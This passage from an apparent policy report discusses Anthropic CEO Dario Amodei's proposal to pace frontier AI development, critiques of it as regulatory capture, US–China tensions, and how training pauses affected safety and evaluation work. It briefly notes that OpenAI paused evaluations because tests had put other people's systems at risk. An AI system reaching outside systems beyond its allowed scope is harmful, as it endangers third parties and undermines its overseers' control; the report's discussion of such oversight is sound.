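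Other critics think the companies are asking for rules out of self-interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies from start-ups that cannot afford to comply. Amodei's proposal applies only to frontier developers, so most start-ups would be exempt at first. But a start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier would still have to pay for evaluators and secure computing, and fund itself through the long wait between models. The charge of regulatory capture therefore has some merit even with an exemption for small companies.

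The magazine also questions METR's independence. It reports that some of METR's money came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. This connection is a good reason to let somebody other than Anthropic choose the evaluators, though it does not show that METR's findings are biased. The article is less reliable on Accenture. It says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion, but Anthropic's announcement says each company expects to invest at least that much of its own money.

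Trump has resisted new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the September agreement to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The administration mainly argues that rules could make American companies lose their lead over China. Amodei shares part of this fear, and opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

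Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips and limiting its use of foreign data centres, so a Chinese official could easily conclude that an American call for "pacing" is a way to preserve America's lead. Sharing information about accidents would require less trust than a joint limit on training, because neither country would have to stop anything.

### What the pauses did to safety work

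As part of the slowdown, Anthropic transferred dozens of technical staff to safety work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is far more than the dozen or so people who worked on technical AI safety at the leading organisations in 2016, though many of the transferred staff work on security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which is valuable maintenance but mostly not research. Newcomers also need time to learn the subject, so it is too early to judge their results.

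Anthropic's 14-day wait could give safety researchers a short time with a new model before other teams use it to develop the next one. The researchers can start only after the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. If that check takes ten days, they will have a four-day head start. Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would leave enough time for a more serious investigation.

Funding for outside evaluation may grow much more than funding for other safety research. If Anthropic and Accenture each invest $1 billion evenly over five years, together they will spend $400 million a year. Britain's Alignment Project had raised about $36 million in total by February. However, the companies only expect to invest this money, and it will go towards building an evaluation business, so a university researcher with an idea for a new safety method may receive none of it.

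A drawback of OpenAI's September pause was that it stopped evaluations as well as training, which interrupted some of the company's own safety research. The aim was to make the rest of that research safer, which was reasonable because tests had put other people's systems at risk. OpenAI has not published which studies it delayed or for how long. A more selective pause would stop only the tests that can reach outside systems, until the company has secured them.
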